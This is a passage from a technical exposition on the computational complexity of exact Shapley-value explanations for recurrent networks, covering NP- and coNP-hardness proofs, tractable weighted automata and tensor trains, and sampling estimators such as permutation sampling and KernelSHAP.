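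Now put $m$ such chains side by side, one for each string, and let the network output 1 if one half minus the sum of their last units is at least 0. The last units hold whole numbers, so this happens only when all of them are 0. The network accepts precisely the strings that solve the problem, and it has only $m(T+1)$ units. (One sentence in the paper's appendix pairs a solvable problem with a network that accepts nothing. The construction gives the opposite.)

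The network built from the strings 000, 011 and 101 accepts only 001. With uniformly random symbols as the background, the exact Shapley values for the rejected sequence 000 are $(\tfrac1{12},\tfrac1{12},-\tfrac7{24})$. The first two values are positive because those symbols match 001, and the third is negative because that symbol rules 001 out. The values sum to $-1/8$. Subtracting this sum from the network's output on 000, which is 0, gives the share of all strings that the network accepts, $1/8$. If 110 is added to the list, the network accepts no strings and all three values are 0.

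The construction also limits how much any method can improve on brute force. With two symbols there are $2^T$ possible sequences, and running the network on all of them gives every output needed for the exact values. *Can You Solve Closest String Faster than Exhaustive Search?* (2023) proves that no method solves the binary problem in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)T}$, times a polynomial in the number of strings, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that no method for solving satisfiability problems in logic is much faster than trying every assignment. Because building the network takes little computation, the same limit applies to exact interventional values, so each additional event must roughly double the work in the worst case.

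### Weighted voting and baseline values

The first proof does not work for the baseline game. Baseline values sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, which takes only two runs of the network to compute, so their sum gives no information about other sequences. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) notes that the equivalence with expected outputs does not hold for Shapley values in general. Baseline values therefore need a separate proof, which Marzouk and colleagues base on voting.

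In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its members' votes total at least a quota $q$. A winning coalition has value 1 and a losing coalition has value 0. A player who never turns a losing coalition into a winning one is a *dummy*, the voting literature's name for a null player.

Suppose three players have 3, 3 and 1 votes. With a quota of 5, the first two players win together, but neither can win with the third, because 3 + 1 is 4. The third player is a dummy, and the Shapley values are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. With a quota of 4, any two players win, so the players are interchangeable and each gets $1/3$. Lowering the quota by one vote therefore raises the third player's value from 0 to that of players with three times as many votes.

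Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof: a coalition that the player turns from losing to winning. Its coNP-hardness follows from the partition problem, which asks whether numbers summing to $2A$ can be split into two groups that each sum to $A$. Each number becomes a player with that many votes, a last player has a single vote, and the quota is $A+1$. The last player changes the outcome only for a coalition with exactly $A$ votes, so it is a dummy exactly when there is no equal split.

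A ReLU network can compute this game with the same kind of chain as before. When the symbol is 1, unit $j+1$ adds the votes of player $j$ to the number that unit $j$ held one step earlier, and when the symbol is 0, it copies that number. The last unit finally holds the coalition's total, and the network outputs 1 if that total reaches the quota. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so for the coalition of players 1 and 3 in the example, the network receives 101. Its running totals are 3, 3 and 4, so it outputs 1 with a quota of 4 and 0 with a quota of 5.

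The baseline game of this network is the voting game itself, so the two have the same Shapley values. Adding a player never makes a winning coalition lose, so no marginal contribution is negative. An event's value is therefore 0 if its player is a dummy and positive otherwise. The main text states this correctly, but the appendix again reverses the direction. Even deciding whether one event has a baseline value of zero is coNP-hard.

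The baseline game is an interventional game with a single background sequence, so the hardness result extends to interventional values with a data set as background. Marzouk and colleagues extend it in the same way to averages of baseline values over a data set, since the data set might contain only one sequence.

Both proofs use sequences of symbols, which may look like a restriction. Marzouk and colleagues say that their hardness results for neural networks also hold for continuous inputs, and for the voting proof this is easy to see. If events can carry numbers, a single hidden unit is enough:

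$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad h_0=0.$$

The network receives the votes $(3,3,1)$ as input, the baseline is all zeros, and the output comes from comparing $h_T$ with the quota. Although this network is about as small as a recurrent network can be, deciding whether one of its events has a Shapley value of zero is coNP-hard.

### Outputs without a threshold

The networks in both proofs end with a yes or no, whereas a forecasting network outputs a number. It would be reasonable to hope that the difficulty comes from the threshold, since a tiny change in the total can flip the result. Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, prove otherwise, although their subject is the division of a bankrupt firm's assets. They study the game

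$$v(S)=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_{i\in S}w_i-w_0\Bigr),$$

which is what the one-unit network computes if its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_T-w_0)$ instead of a comparison with the quota.

This reduction also starts from the partition problem. It doubles every number in the list, adds an extra player of weight 1, and sets $w_0$ to $M+1$, where $M$ is the sum of the original numbers. The extra player adds 1 to a coalition with a total above $M$ and nothing to any other. If the players who arrive before the extra player have total $P$ in one order, they have total $2M-P$ in the reverse order, because the doubled weights sum to $2M$. Unless $P=M$, exactly one of these totals is above $M$, so the extra player adds an average of $1/2$ over the two orders. If $P=M$, it adds nothing in either. The extra player's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so it is exactly $1/2$ if the original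 list has no equal split and less than $1/2$ if it has one.

The list $(1,2)$ cannot be split into two parts with equal sums. Its game has weights 2, 4 and 1 with $w_0=4$, and the last player's Shapley value is $1/2$. The list $(1,1)$ can be split equally. Its game has weights 2, 2 and 1 with $w_0=3$, and the last player's Shapley value is $1/3$.

### Large weights and small ones

The voting proof needs very large numbers, because dynamic programming finds the exact Shapley values quickly when the votes are small whole numbers. It counts how many coalitions of the other players have each combination of size and total votes, instead of listing every coalition. It starts with the empty coalition and adds one player at a time. Each new count is the old count plus the number of coalitions that reach that size and total when the new player joins. Player $i$ is decisive for the coalitions with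 totals from $q-w_i$ to $q-1$, and the Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so the final counts are enough to compute the player's exact value.

In the example with a quota of 4, the third player is decisive only for coalitions with exactly 3 votes. There are two such coalitions, each with one member and a weight of $1/6$, so the player's value is $1/3$. With 50 players who have at most 100 votes each, the table has about 250,000 entries, and filling it takes about 12 million additions per player. Enumeration would have to check $10^{15}$ coalitions. Yamazaki and Matsui adapt the method to their game, where the time per player grows with the square of the number of players times the size of the estate.

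The method is useless if the votes have 50 digits, because the table then needs around $10^{50}$ columns. Voting games are hard when the numbers are enormous compared with the length of the sequence. Networks usually store their weights with limited precision (a standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to about 17 million), so it is doubtful whether the voting proof applies to a network in ordinary use.

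The closest-string proof doesn't have this problem. Apart from the one half in the output, its weights are whole numbers no larger than $T$. Baseline values are hard with small weights as well, as a combination of the two proofs shows. Let the first $T-1$ events spell out a binary string, run the closest-string chains on it, and write $e_1,\dots,e_m$ for their last units after event $T-1$. Then add one unit that computes, at the last event,

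$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-e_1-\dots-e_m-[x_T=0]\bigr).$$

The output is 1 if the last symbol is 1 and the string before it is close enough to all $m$ strings, and 0 otherwise. The input is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so every binary string corresponds to one coalition of the first $T-1$ events. The last event has a positive Shapley value exactly when a closest string exists. No weight exceeds $T$, and the output needs no threshold. Marzouk and colleagues similarly use an extra input to prove that baseline values are NP-hard to compute for random forests that classify by majority vote.

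### LSTMs and GRUs

None of these theorems covers LSTMs. The only recurrent models in Marzouk and colleagues' results are ReLU networks, for which exact values are hard to compute, and weighted automata, for which they are not. A follow-up, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), adds results for linear recurrent networks and for networks with binary weights, but not for LSTMs. The closest results concern sigmoid units, which LSTMs use as gates. One is Van den Broeck and colleagues' #P-hardness result. The other, from Marzouk and colleagues' first paper, is that baseline values of feedforward sigmoid networks cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = coNP (equivalently, P = NP).

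The hardness result carries over to LSTMs because an LSTM can simulate the voting network closely enough. A large bias keeps the forget gate extremely close to 1, and the other two gates are held constant. The candidate content is $\tanh(a x_t)$ with a very small $a$, since $\tanh$ is almost linear near zero. The memory cell then holds the running total of the votes, up to a constant factor and a small error. A suitable bias and a suitable $a$, both of which can be written with few digits, keep this error below half a vote. If the output threshold corresponds to $q-\tfrac12$ votes, the LSTM gives the right answer for every coalition, so its baseline values are exactly those of the voting game. A GRU whose gate $u_t$ stays close to 1 can do the same.

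Exact baseline values are therefore coNP-hard to compute for LSTMs and GRUs that make yes/no decisions. They are also hard to compute for networks that output a probability. Marzouk and colleagues show this for feedforward networks by using a sigmoid so steep that every output is within a tiny $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. A dummy then has a value of at most $\varepsilon$, and every other player has a larger value. The same output layer works on top of an LSTM. This argument needs large numbers because the voting game does.

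### Constructed networks and trained ones

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm computes exact Shapley values for every ReLU recurrent network, though one could still exist for most of them. The proofs use networks with hand-picked weights and don't show whether training ever produces similar ones.

The proofs give some idea of what a hard case looks like. According to *Parameterized Intractability of Motif Search Problems*, the closest string problem can be solved reasonably fast when either the permitted distance or the number of strings is small. A hard case needs both to grow, and since every string adds $T+1$ units, the hard networks built from this problem must also be wide. The network built from the voting game needs only one unit but very large weights. A network with few units and small whole-number weights matches neither kind of hard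 case.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* shows that computing interventional values is NP-hard for feedforward networks whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$, even with just one hidden layer, if that layer can be as wide as necessary. If the width is fixed, the computation takes polynomial time however many layers there are.

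## Recurrent models whose exact values can be computed quickly

The hard networks in the proofs all apply a nonlinear function to a running state, either at every step or at the end. Without such a function, a recurrent network's Shapley values are easy to compute. An example is the network $h_t=Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b$ with no ReLU and output $O^\top h_T$. Adding event $t$ to any coalition changes the output by the same amount, so the event's baseline Shapley value is $O^\top W^{T-t}U(x_t-x'_t)$.

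This case is too easy to be much of a test, because the events never interact. In a weighted automaton they do. It has one matrix $A_\sigma$ for each symbol, an initial vector $\alpha$ and a final vector $\beta$, and its output is

$$f(x)=\alpha^\top A_{x_1}A_{x_2}\cdots A_{x_T}\,\beta.$$

Each event multiplies the state by its own matrix, so its effect depends on all the other events. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) extends these models from symbols to vectors. Each event's matrix is then a sum of fixed matrices, weighted by the event's features. The calculation below works for both symbols and vectors.

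### One polynomial for all coalitions

Let $b_1,\dots,b_T$ be the baseline sequence. The output for a coalition is a product of $T$ matrices, with $A_{x_t}$ in place $t$ if event $t$ is present and $A_{b_t}$ if it is absent. Now attach a factor $z$ to every real event and add the two options at each step. With two events, this gives

$$(zA_{x_1}+A_{b_1})(zA_{x_2}+A_{b_2})=A_{b_1}A_{b_2}+z\,(A_{x_1}A_{b_2}+A_{b_1}A_{x_2})+z^2A_{x_1}A_{x_2}.$$

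Every coalition appears once, and the power of $z$ is its size. The same holds for $T$ events, so the outputs of all coalitions of size $k$ sum to the coefficient of $z^k$ in

$$\alpha^\top\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{T}(zA_{x_t}+A_{b_t})\Bigr]\beta .$$

A program can compute the sums without writing out the $2^T$ terms. For each coalition size $k$, it keeps one vector $p_k$, the sum of the states reached so far by all coalitions of that size. At event $t$ it replaces $p_k$ with $p_{k-1}^\top A_{x_t}+p_k^\top A_{b_t}$. After the last event it has at most $T+1$ vectors, and multiplying each by $\beta$ gives the sums.

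For the Shapley value of event $i$, replace the factor for that event with $A_{x_i}-A_{b_i}$, without a $z$. The coefficient of $z^k$ is then $m_k$, the sum of the event's marginal contributions to all coalitions of size $k$. The Shapley weights depend only on size, so

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{k!\,(T-1-k)!}{T!}\,m_k .$$

The smallest example has $1\times1$ matrices. Let $A_x=2$ for every real event, $A_b=1$ for every baseline event and $\alpha=\beta=1$, with three events. Then

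$$(1+2z)^3=1+6z+12z^2+8z^3 .$$

The output is 1 for the empty coalition, 2 for each single event, 4 for each pair and 8 for the full coalition, which matches the coefficients. Each event has the polynomial $(2-1)(1+2z)^2=1+4z+4z^2$, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot4+\tfrac13\cdot4=\tfrac73$. The three values sum to $8-1=7$.

This automaton has interactions of every order. Its game $v(S)=2^{|S|}$ is the sum of the unanimity games of all subsets, each with weight 1, so each event gets 1 for itself, $\tfrac12$ for each of the two pairs that contain it and $\tfrac13$ for the triple. High-order interactions alone therefore don't make exact values hard to compute.

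Repeating the calculation for each event wastes work, since the products before and after event $i$ are mostly the same as for its neighbors. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) removes this kind of repetition for another family of models by storing the polynomials for everything before and everything after each feature. For an automaton, the integral from the hardness section leads to a simple version. Let $B_t(q)=qA_{x_t}+(1-q)A_{b_t}$. Then

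$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\alpha^\top\Bigl[\prod_{t<i}B_t(q)\Bigr](A_{x_i}-A_{b_i})\Bigl[\prod_{t>i}B_t(q)\Bigr]\beta\,dq .$$

In the example, $B_t(q)=1+q$, and the integral of $(1+q)^2$ is again $7/3$. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $T-1$, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration, integrates it exactly using about $T/2$ values of $q$. At each $q$, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough for all the events. With 50 events and 32 states, this takes about five million multiplications, while enumeration takes $10^{15}$ runs.

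### Where a nonlinearity breaks the calculation

The method works because multiplying a sum of states by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each state and then adding, which isn't true of applying a ReLU. If two coalitions have states 1 and $-1$ before the ReLU, their states afterwards are 1 and 0, which sum to 1, but applying the ReLU to the sum of the original states gives 0. The program would have to store each coalition's state separately, and after $t$ events there can be $2^t$ states.

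Applying a nonlinearity only to the final output makes exact Shapley values just as hard to compute. In the one-unit network that adds up votes, no total is negative, so the ReLU never changes anything and the updates are linear. The computation is hard only because the network compares the final total with the quota. The polynomial therefore gives exact values for an automaton's raw score, but not for the yes/no decision based on that score or the probability a sigmoid computes from it. Applying a sigmoid was already enough to make exact values hard to compute for logistic regression.

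A ReLU network is still linear over any set of inputs that activate the same units, and *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses this property. It computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on exact Shapley values and tightens them by splitting the problem into branches. In a linear model, a player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the bounds meet in the first round. For a ReLU network, they meet once the contribution is linear within each branch. The running time depends on the number of branches required, and the hardness proofs imply that some networks require very many.

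### Random replacements

The interventional game is no harder for an automaton. If the replacements are independent, each $A_{b_t}$ becomes the average of the matrices $A_\sigma$, weighted by the symbol probabilities. For a data set of $m$ sequences, one can compute the baseline values with each sequence as the baseline and average the $m$ results.

Marzouk and colleagues prove a more general result, in which the replacements come from a hidden Markov model. This model moves at random among a few hidden conditions and emits a symbol at each step, so symbols far apart can depend on each other. Let $H_\sigma$ hold the probabilities of emitting $\sigma$ while moving from one condition to another, and let $H$ be the sum of these matrices over all symbols. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ pairs every condition with every automaton state, so five conditions and 32 states give an automaton with 160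 states. An absent event contributes the matrix $\sum_\sigma H_\sigma\otimes A_\sigma$, and a present event contributes $H\otimes A_{x_t}$, because the hidden Markov model still takes a step but the automaton reads the real symbol. The polynomial is otherwise unchanged.

The paper's own, more elaborate proof represents each coalition as a string and builds a second automaton, with on the order of $T^3$ states, that outputs the coalition's Shapley weight. This approach also gives Shapley values averaged over the whole data distribution in polynomial time.

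Conditional Shapley values are hard to compute in some cases, but Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, prove that they take polynomial time when the data form an ordinary Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In such a chain, the missing symbols in a gap depend only on the kept symbols at either end. One can therefore compute the average matrix product for each gap separately and build up the coalitions from one kept symbol to the next. The method extends to chains in which each symbol depends on a small number of preceding symbols.

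With hidden conditions, the gaps are no longer independent, because every kept symbol gives some information about the condition in every gap. The conditional output is a fraction,

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\,\mathbf 1\{z_S=x_S\}\bigr]}{P(z_S=x_S)},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both parts take little work for any one coalition, but the fraction is not generally a product of small matrices, so the sum over coalitions doesn't collapse. A data set causes the same trouble, since the denominator is then the share of its sequences that agree with $x$ on $S$. For weighted automata, the results are as follows.

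| Distribution of the data | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Finite data set | polynomial time | NP-hard |

So even for a linear recurrent model, someone who wants conditional values has to choose a simple enough model of the data.

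### Tensor trains, width and depth

The outputs for all coalitions form a table with one two-valued index per event, showing whether the event is in the coalition. A tensor network stores such a large table as a set of small arrays and recovers any entry by multiplying the arrays and summing over their shared indices. If the arrays form a chain, the network is called a tensor train, and each entry is a product of matrices, one for each position. A tensor train is therefore a weighted automaton that may use different matrices at different steps.

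In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk and colleagues prove that exact interventional values for tensor trains can be computed quickly in parallel. The time grows as the square of the logarithm of the problem's size, provided that the number of processors can grow polynomially. As in ParaRNN, processors can multiply neighboring matrices simultaneously, so a chain of 50 shrinks to 25, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 in six rounds. The theorem also covers linear recurrent networks, decision trees and sums of trees, because these all convert into tensor trains. It doesn't extend to tensor networks of arbitrary shape, for which the problem is #P-hard.

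Binarized networks, which are feedforward networks whose weights and activations are all $\pm1$, are tractable at a fixed width but not at a fixed depth. The proof for fixed width uses the same conversion. Converting such a network takes time $R^W$ times a polynomial in its depth and number of inputs, where $W$ is the width and $R$ is the largest number of matching inputs any unit needs to switch on.

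The factor $R^W$ comes from reading the inputs one at a time while keeping a counter for each unit in the first layer. A counter can stop at $R$, since further matches change nothing, so $W$ counters have roughly $R^W$ joint settings. After the last input, the counters determine the first layer's outputs and therefore everything that follows, so deeper layers add no counters. With $W=5$ and $R=10$ there are about 100,000 settings, and with $W=20$ about $10^{20}$. If only the width is fixed, $R$ can still grow with the number of inputs, so the running time is polynomial but its exponent rises with $W$. If $R$ is also fixed, the exponent no longer depends on the width.

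Exact Shapley values can also be computed quickly for recurrent networks with few binary units. A network with $W$ such units has at most $2^W$ hidden states, so a program can count the coalitions of each size that reach each state, much as the dynamic programming method counts coalitions by total votes. A network with ten units has at most 1,024 states, which is manageable for a sequence of any reasonable length, but one with 32 units can have more than four billion. The nonlinearity doesn't prevent fast computation as long as many coalitions end up in the same state.

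### Explaining a fitted substitute

Most trained networks are neither linear nor tiny. One option is to fit a weighted automaton or a tensor network to such a network and compute exact Shapley values for the substitute. These values have no sampling error, but their accuracy for the original network depends on how closely the substitute matches it.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) extracts a weighted automaton from a recurrent network by querying the network. The method records the network's outputs in a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings, and adds rows until each new one is close to a linear combination of the existing ones. The table then determines an automaton. Next, the method searches for a string on which the automaton and the network differ by more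 than a set tolerance, and extends the table if it finds one. To choose which strings to try, it fits a regression that maps the network's hidden states to the automaton's states.

The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the original networks. That speedup would let enumeration handle only about ten more events, so the main gain is that the polynomial method becomes available. The automata were also accurate, but the test was favorable because the networks had learned from data generated by random weighted automata. On a network trained to recognize balanced parentheses, which no weighted automaton can do in general, the approximation was accurate only up to a certain nesting depth. The inputs must also be symbols from a finite alphabet, so measurements such as temperatures have to be grouped into classes first.

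*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (2021) describes other extraction methods that treat the language model as a black box and don't use its training data. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) extends extraction to natural language tasks, but explains the network with the automaton's transition matrices rather than Shapley values.

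It is hard to guarantee that a substitute is good enough. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can decide in every case whether a weighted automaton and a ReLU recurrent language model agree on all strings. Even approximating their largest disagreement over a finite range of strings is NP-hard, and the proof also applies to LSTMs.

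*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) shows that if the substitute's output differs from the original model's by at most $\varepsilon$ for every coalition, each Shapley value differs by at most $2\varepsilon$, because each marginal contribution is a difference between two outputs that are each off by at most $\varepsilon$. The bound is less informative for long sequences, where the total is divided among more events. If 50 events share a total of 1, their average value is 0.02, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows an error as large as that average.

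Their method, TN-SHAP, fits a tensor network to a model's behavior around a group of similar inputs, then extracts the Shapley values with a polynomial calculation like the one above. They tested it on feedforward networks with 8 to 10 input features, where enumeration gives the exact values. On a diabetes data set, the average cosine similarity with the exact values was 0.994 (a similarity of 1 means that two lists of values are proportional). Fitting took about 250 model evaluations for each group of 100 inputs. Each explanation then took 3 milliseconds, or 68 milliseconds including its share of the fitting time. A sampling method reached 0.990 with 100 evaluations and 0.980 with 1,000. Its accuracy oddly fell with more samples, so the comparison is not strong evidence that TN-SHAP is more accurate. The tensor network was much less reliable about interactions, with a similarity of 0.64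 for pairs of features and 0.14 for triples.

With more inputs, a substitute can fit the model well overall and still explain it poorly. Heidari and colleagues also tested functions of 50 and 100 inputs in which only a tenth of the inputs had any effect. For a degree-ten polynomial with 50 inputs, the substitute explained 90% of the variation in the output but identified only 64% of the inputs that mattered. In the best case, a smoother function of 100 inputs, it identified 98%.

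*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a separate substitute for each explanation. The substitute's only input is which players are present, not the model's features. On small molecules, the values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones after as few as 50 model evaluations. The connections between the substitute's arrays follow the bonds of the molecule, and for a sequence the natural counterpart would be a chain. Neither method's tests included a recurrent network, so it is unknown whether the accuracy carries over.

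The paper also gives a lower bound on the size of an exact substitute. If the sequence is cut after event $t$, the outputs of all coalitions form a matrix with a row for each subset of the events before the cut and a column for each subset of those after it. A chain that reproduces every output needs at least as many states at the cut as the rank of this matrix. Some voting networks therefore need very large chains. In one example with 50 events, the first 25 have $1,2,4,\dots,2^{24}$ votes, the last 25 have the same votes, and the quota is $2^{25}-1$. The matrix at the midpoint then has full rank, so an exact substitute needs more than 33 million states.

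A low rank does not guarantee a good fit either. The four-unit network that outputs 1 for a single coalition has a matrix with one nonzero entry, so its rank is 1 and a chain with one state reproduces the network exactly. But the network will almost certainly output 0 for all of a few hundred random coalitions of 50 events, and a chain fitted to those outputs will then output only zeros too.

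## Estimating Shapley values from sampled coalitions

A Shapley value is an average, so it can be estimated from a random sample. Sampling is model-agnostic, so it works for an LSTM as well as for a linear model. Its basic error bound holds for any network with a bounded output, including the networks built for the hardness proofs. But the bound is on additive error, and an estimate with an additive error of up to 0.01 can't distinguish a value of 0.000001 from zero.

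### Sampling orders of arrival

The simplest estimate averages each player's marginal contributions over a random sample of arrival orders instead of all of them. Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed this for games in general in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), and Štrumbelj and Kononenko adapted it to explain model predictions. For the baseline game, the method works as follows.

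1. Run the network on the baseline sequence.
2. Put the players in a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. Restore the players to their real values one at a time in this order. Run the network after each change, and credit the player with the change in the output.
4. Repeat from the baseline sequence with $m$ orderings in total, and average each player's credits.

One ordering of $n$ players takes $n+1$ model evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for each player. The first and last coalitions are the same in every ordering, so a program that stores their outputs needs only $n-1$ new evaluations for each additional ordering.

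When the players are events, rerunning the network only from the restored event onward saves about half of this work. Each ordering restores every event once, so it takes $T+(T-1)+\dots+1=T(T+1)/2$ state updates instead of $T^2$.

The estimate is unbiased because all orderings are equally likely, so each credit has the expected value $\phi_i$, and so does the average of $m$ credits. The estimates also satisfy efficiency for any sample, because the credits within each ordering sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

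A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are accurate. A better check is the standard deviation of a player's credits across orderings, divided by $\sqrt m$. This estimates the typical error, but it can be misleading if the sample has missed a rare but large contribution.

For the interventional game, one can draw a new background sequence with each ordering. The estimate is still unbiased, and it avoids averaging over the whole background, which multiplies the computation needed for exact enumeration.

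### How many orderings are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent random numbers is far from its expected value. If the network's output is between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution is between $-1$ and 1, a range of width 2. For $m$ orderings, the inequality gives

$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\ge e\bigr)\le 2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{2me^2}{2^2}\Bigr)=2\exp\Bigl(-\frac{me^2}{2}\Bigr).$$

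To keep this probability below $d$, it is enough to use

$$m=\frac{2}{e^2}\ln\frac{2}{d}$$

orderings. With $e=0.05$ and $d=0.05$, this is $800\times3.69$, or about 2,950.

The number of players does not appear in the formula. Estimating the value of a single event takes two evaluations per ordering, one just before the event is added and one just after. The total is about 5,900 evaluations, whether the sequence has 20 events or 2,000.

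Replacing $d$ with $d/n$ is enough for all $n$ values to be within $e$ at once. With 50 events, this gives about 6,080 orderings and 300,000 evaluations. At the five million state updates per second used earlier for exact enumeration, these evaluations take three seconds, while computing the exact values would take 360 years.

An error of 0.05 may still be too large, since 50 events that share a total of 1 have an average value of only 0.02. Because $m$ grows as $1/e^2$, reducing the error tenfold to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many orderings, or about five minutes.

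Most networks need fewer orderings than the worst-case number given by Hoeffding's inequality. If no marginal contribution is negative, as in the voting networks, the range has width 1 and 740 orderings are enough, instead of 2,950. If a player's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16 orderings are enough under the usual normal approximation.

### Why this is compatible with NP-hardness

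Sampling can estimate Shapley values to within any fixed additive error in polynomial time, even for networks whose exact values are NP-hard to compute. These results are consistent because the hardness proofs depend on differences far too small to detect by sampling.

Take a voting network with 20 players who have $1,2,4,\dots,2^{19}$ votes and a last player with a single vote. Every coalition of the first 20 has a different total. Pick one coalition of ten and set the quota one vote above its total. The last player then changes the outcome for this coalition and no other, so its Shapley value is

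$$\frac{10!\,10!}{21!}\approx2.6\times10^{-7}.$$

On average, the last player makes a difference in one ordering out of 3.9 million, so an estimate from a few thousand sampled orderings will almost certainly be exactly zero. The additive error is negligible, but the last player would wrongly appear to be a dummy. With 60 other players and a coalition of 30, the value is about $1.4\times10^{-19}$, and it would take around $7\times10^{18}$ sampled orderings to find one in which the last player contributes.

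A guarantee on relative error would settle such cases, since an estimate within, say, 50% of the exact value is zero only if the exact value is zero. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that no fast method can give this guarantee in general, even if it may use randomness and fail a quarter of the time. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, which roughly means that fast randomized methods cannot solve every problem in NP.

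The proof uses formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternatives such as "$a$ and $b$, or $c$ and not $d$". We add a new variable $x$ to a formula as one more alternative and explain an input with $x=1$. If the original formula is true for every input, $x$ never makes a difference, so its Shapley value is zero. Otherwise its value is positive. A method with a relative error below 100% could therefore determine whether a formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

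The result also holds when every alternative has at most two variables, none of them negated, although the proof is much harder. For such formulas, a fast randomized method can estimate the share of accepted inputs with a small relative error. Exact Shapley values and exact expected outputs are equally hard to compute when inputs are independent, but this equivalence does not extend to approximations with a small relative error. A Shapley value is computed from differences between expected outputs, and when two numbers are nearly equal, a small relative error in each can cause a large relative error in their difference.

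The same argument applies to recurrent networks. Deciding whether an event in the one-unit voting network has a baseline value of zero is coNP-hard, so unless NP = RP, no fast method can guarantee a relative error below 100% for every such network.

Arenas and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions, no fast method can always tell which of two features has the larger Shapley value. In a voting network, one can add an event with zero votes, whose value is zero. Deciding whether another event ranks above it then amounts to deciding whether that other event is a dummy. In practice, sampling can rank two events reliably only if their values differ by more than the sampling error.

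### An ordering and its reverse

Sampling orderings in antithetic pairs, each made up of a random ordering and its reverse, often reduces the error without extra computation. In the three-event network, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives $(0,\tfrac12,1)$ and its reverse gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their mean, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac34)$, equals the exact Shapley values. The other two antithetic pairs also give the exact values.

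This happens because the network has no interactions above order two. Suppose players $i$ and $j$ add an amount $a$ only when both are present. Whichever arrives second gets all of it. Each player arrives second in one of the two orderings, so the average gives each of them $a/2$, which is their exact share. The effects of single players do not depend on the order. Zhao and colleagues, who credit the result to Mayer and Wüthrich, conclude that one antithetic pair is exact for any game with interactions of at most order two. With 50 events, one pair takes 100 evaluations.

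Such games include linear forecasters explained through their squared error. The forecast is a sum of separate effects, and squaring a sum produces only products of two terms. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this for the linear forecaster DLinear, where a single pair matched a long sampling run to numerical precision. A recurrent network with no nonlinearity belongs to the same class.

For interactions of order three and above, the benefit varies. For one player, averaging the two credits in $m$ antithetic pairs has the variance

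$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)+\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta,\bar\Delta)}{2m},$$

where $\Delta$ is the player's credit in a random ordering and $\bar\Delta$ its credit in the reverse. With $2m$ independent orderings, the covariance term disappears. Pairing therefore helps if a high credit in one direction tends to go with a low credit in the other.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three players who produce 1 only when all three are present. A player gets credit only for arriving last, and no player can be last in both an ordering and its reverse. The variance of a player's estimated Shapley value is $1/18$ when averaged over an ordering and its reverse, compared with $1/9$ over two independent orderings.

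Pairing an ordering with its reverse can also increase the variance. In the voting network with 3, 3 and 1 votes and a quota of 4, any two players win, so the player who arrives second gets all the credit. That player is also second in the reverse ordering, which therefore adds no information. The average over a pair has variance $2/9$, twice that of the average over two independent orderings.

### KernelSHAP

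In permutation sampling, each evaluation contributes to the estimates of only two players, the one who has just arrived and the next one. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses every evaluation for all the players. It treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression that predicts a coalition's output by adding up the values of its members. The coefficients minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom ns\,s\,(n-s)},$$

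subject to $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The function $w$ is the Shapley kernel. It is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit must match both of them exactly, which is where the constraint comes from.

To see why the regression gives the Shapley values, compare two players $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, the weighted errors of the coalitions that contain $i$ have the same sum as those of the coalitions that contain $j$. Coalitions with both players cancel, which leaves

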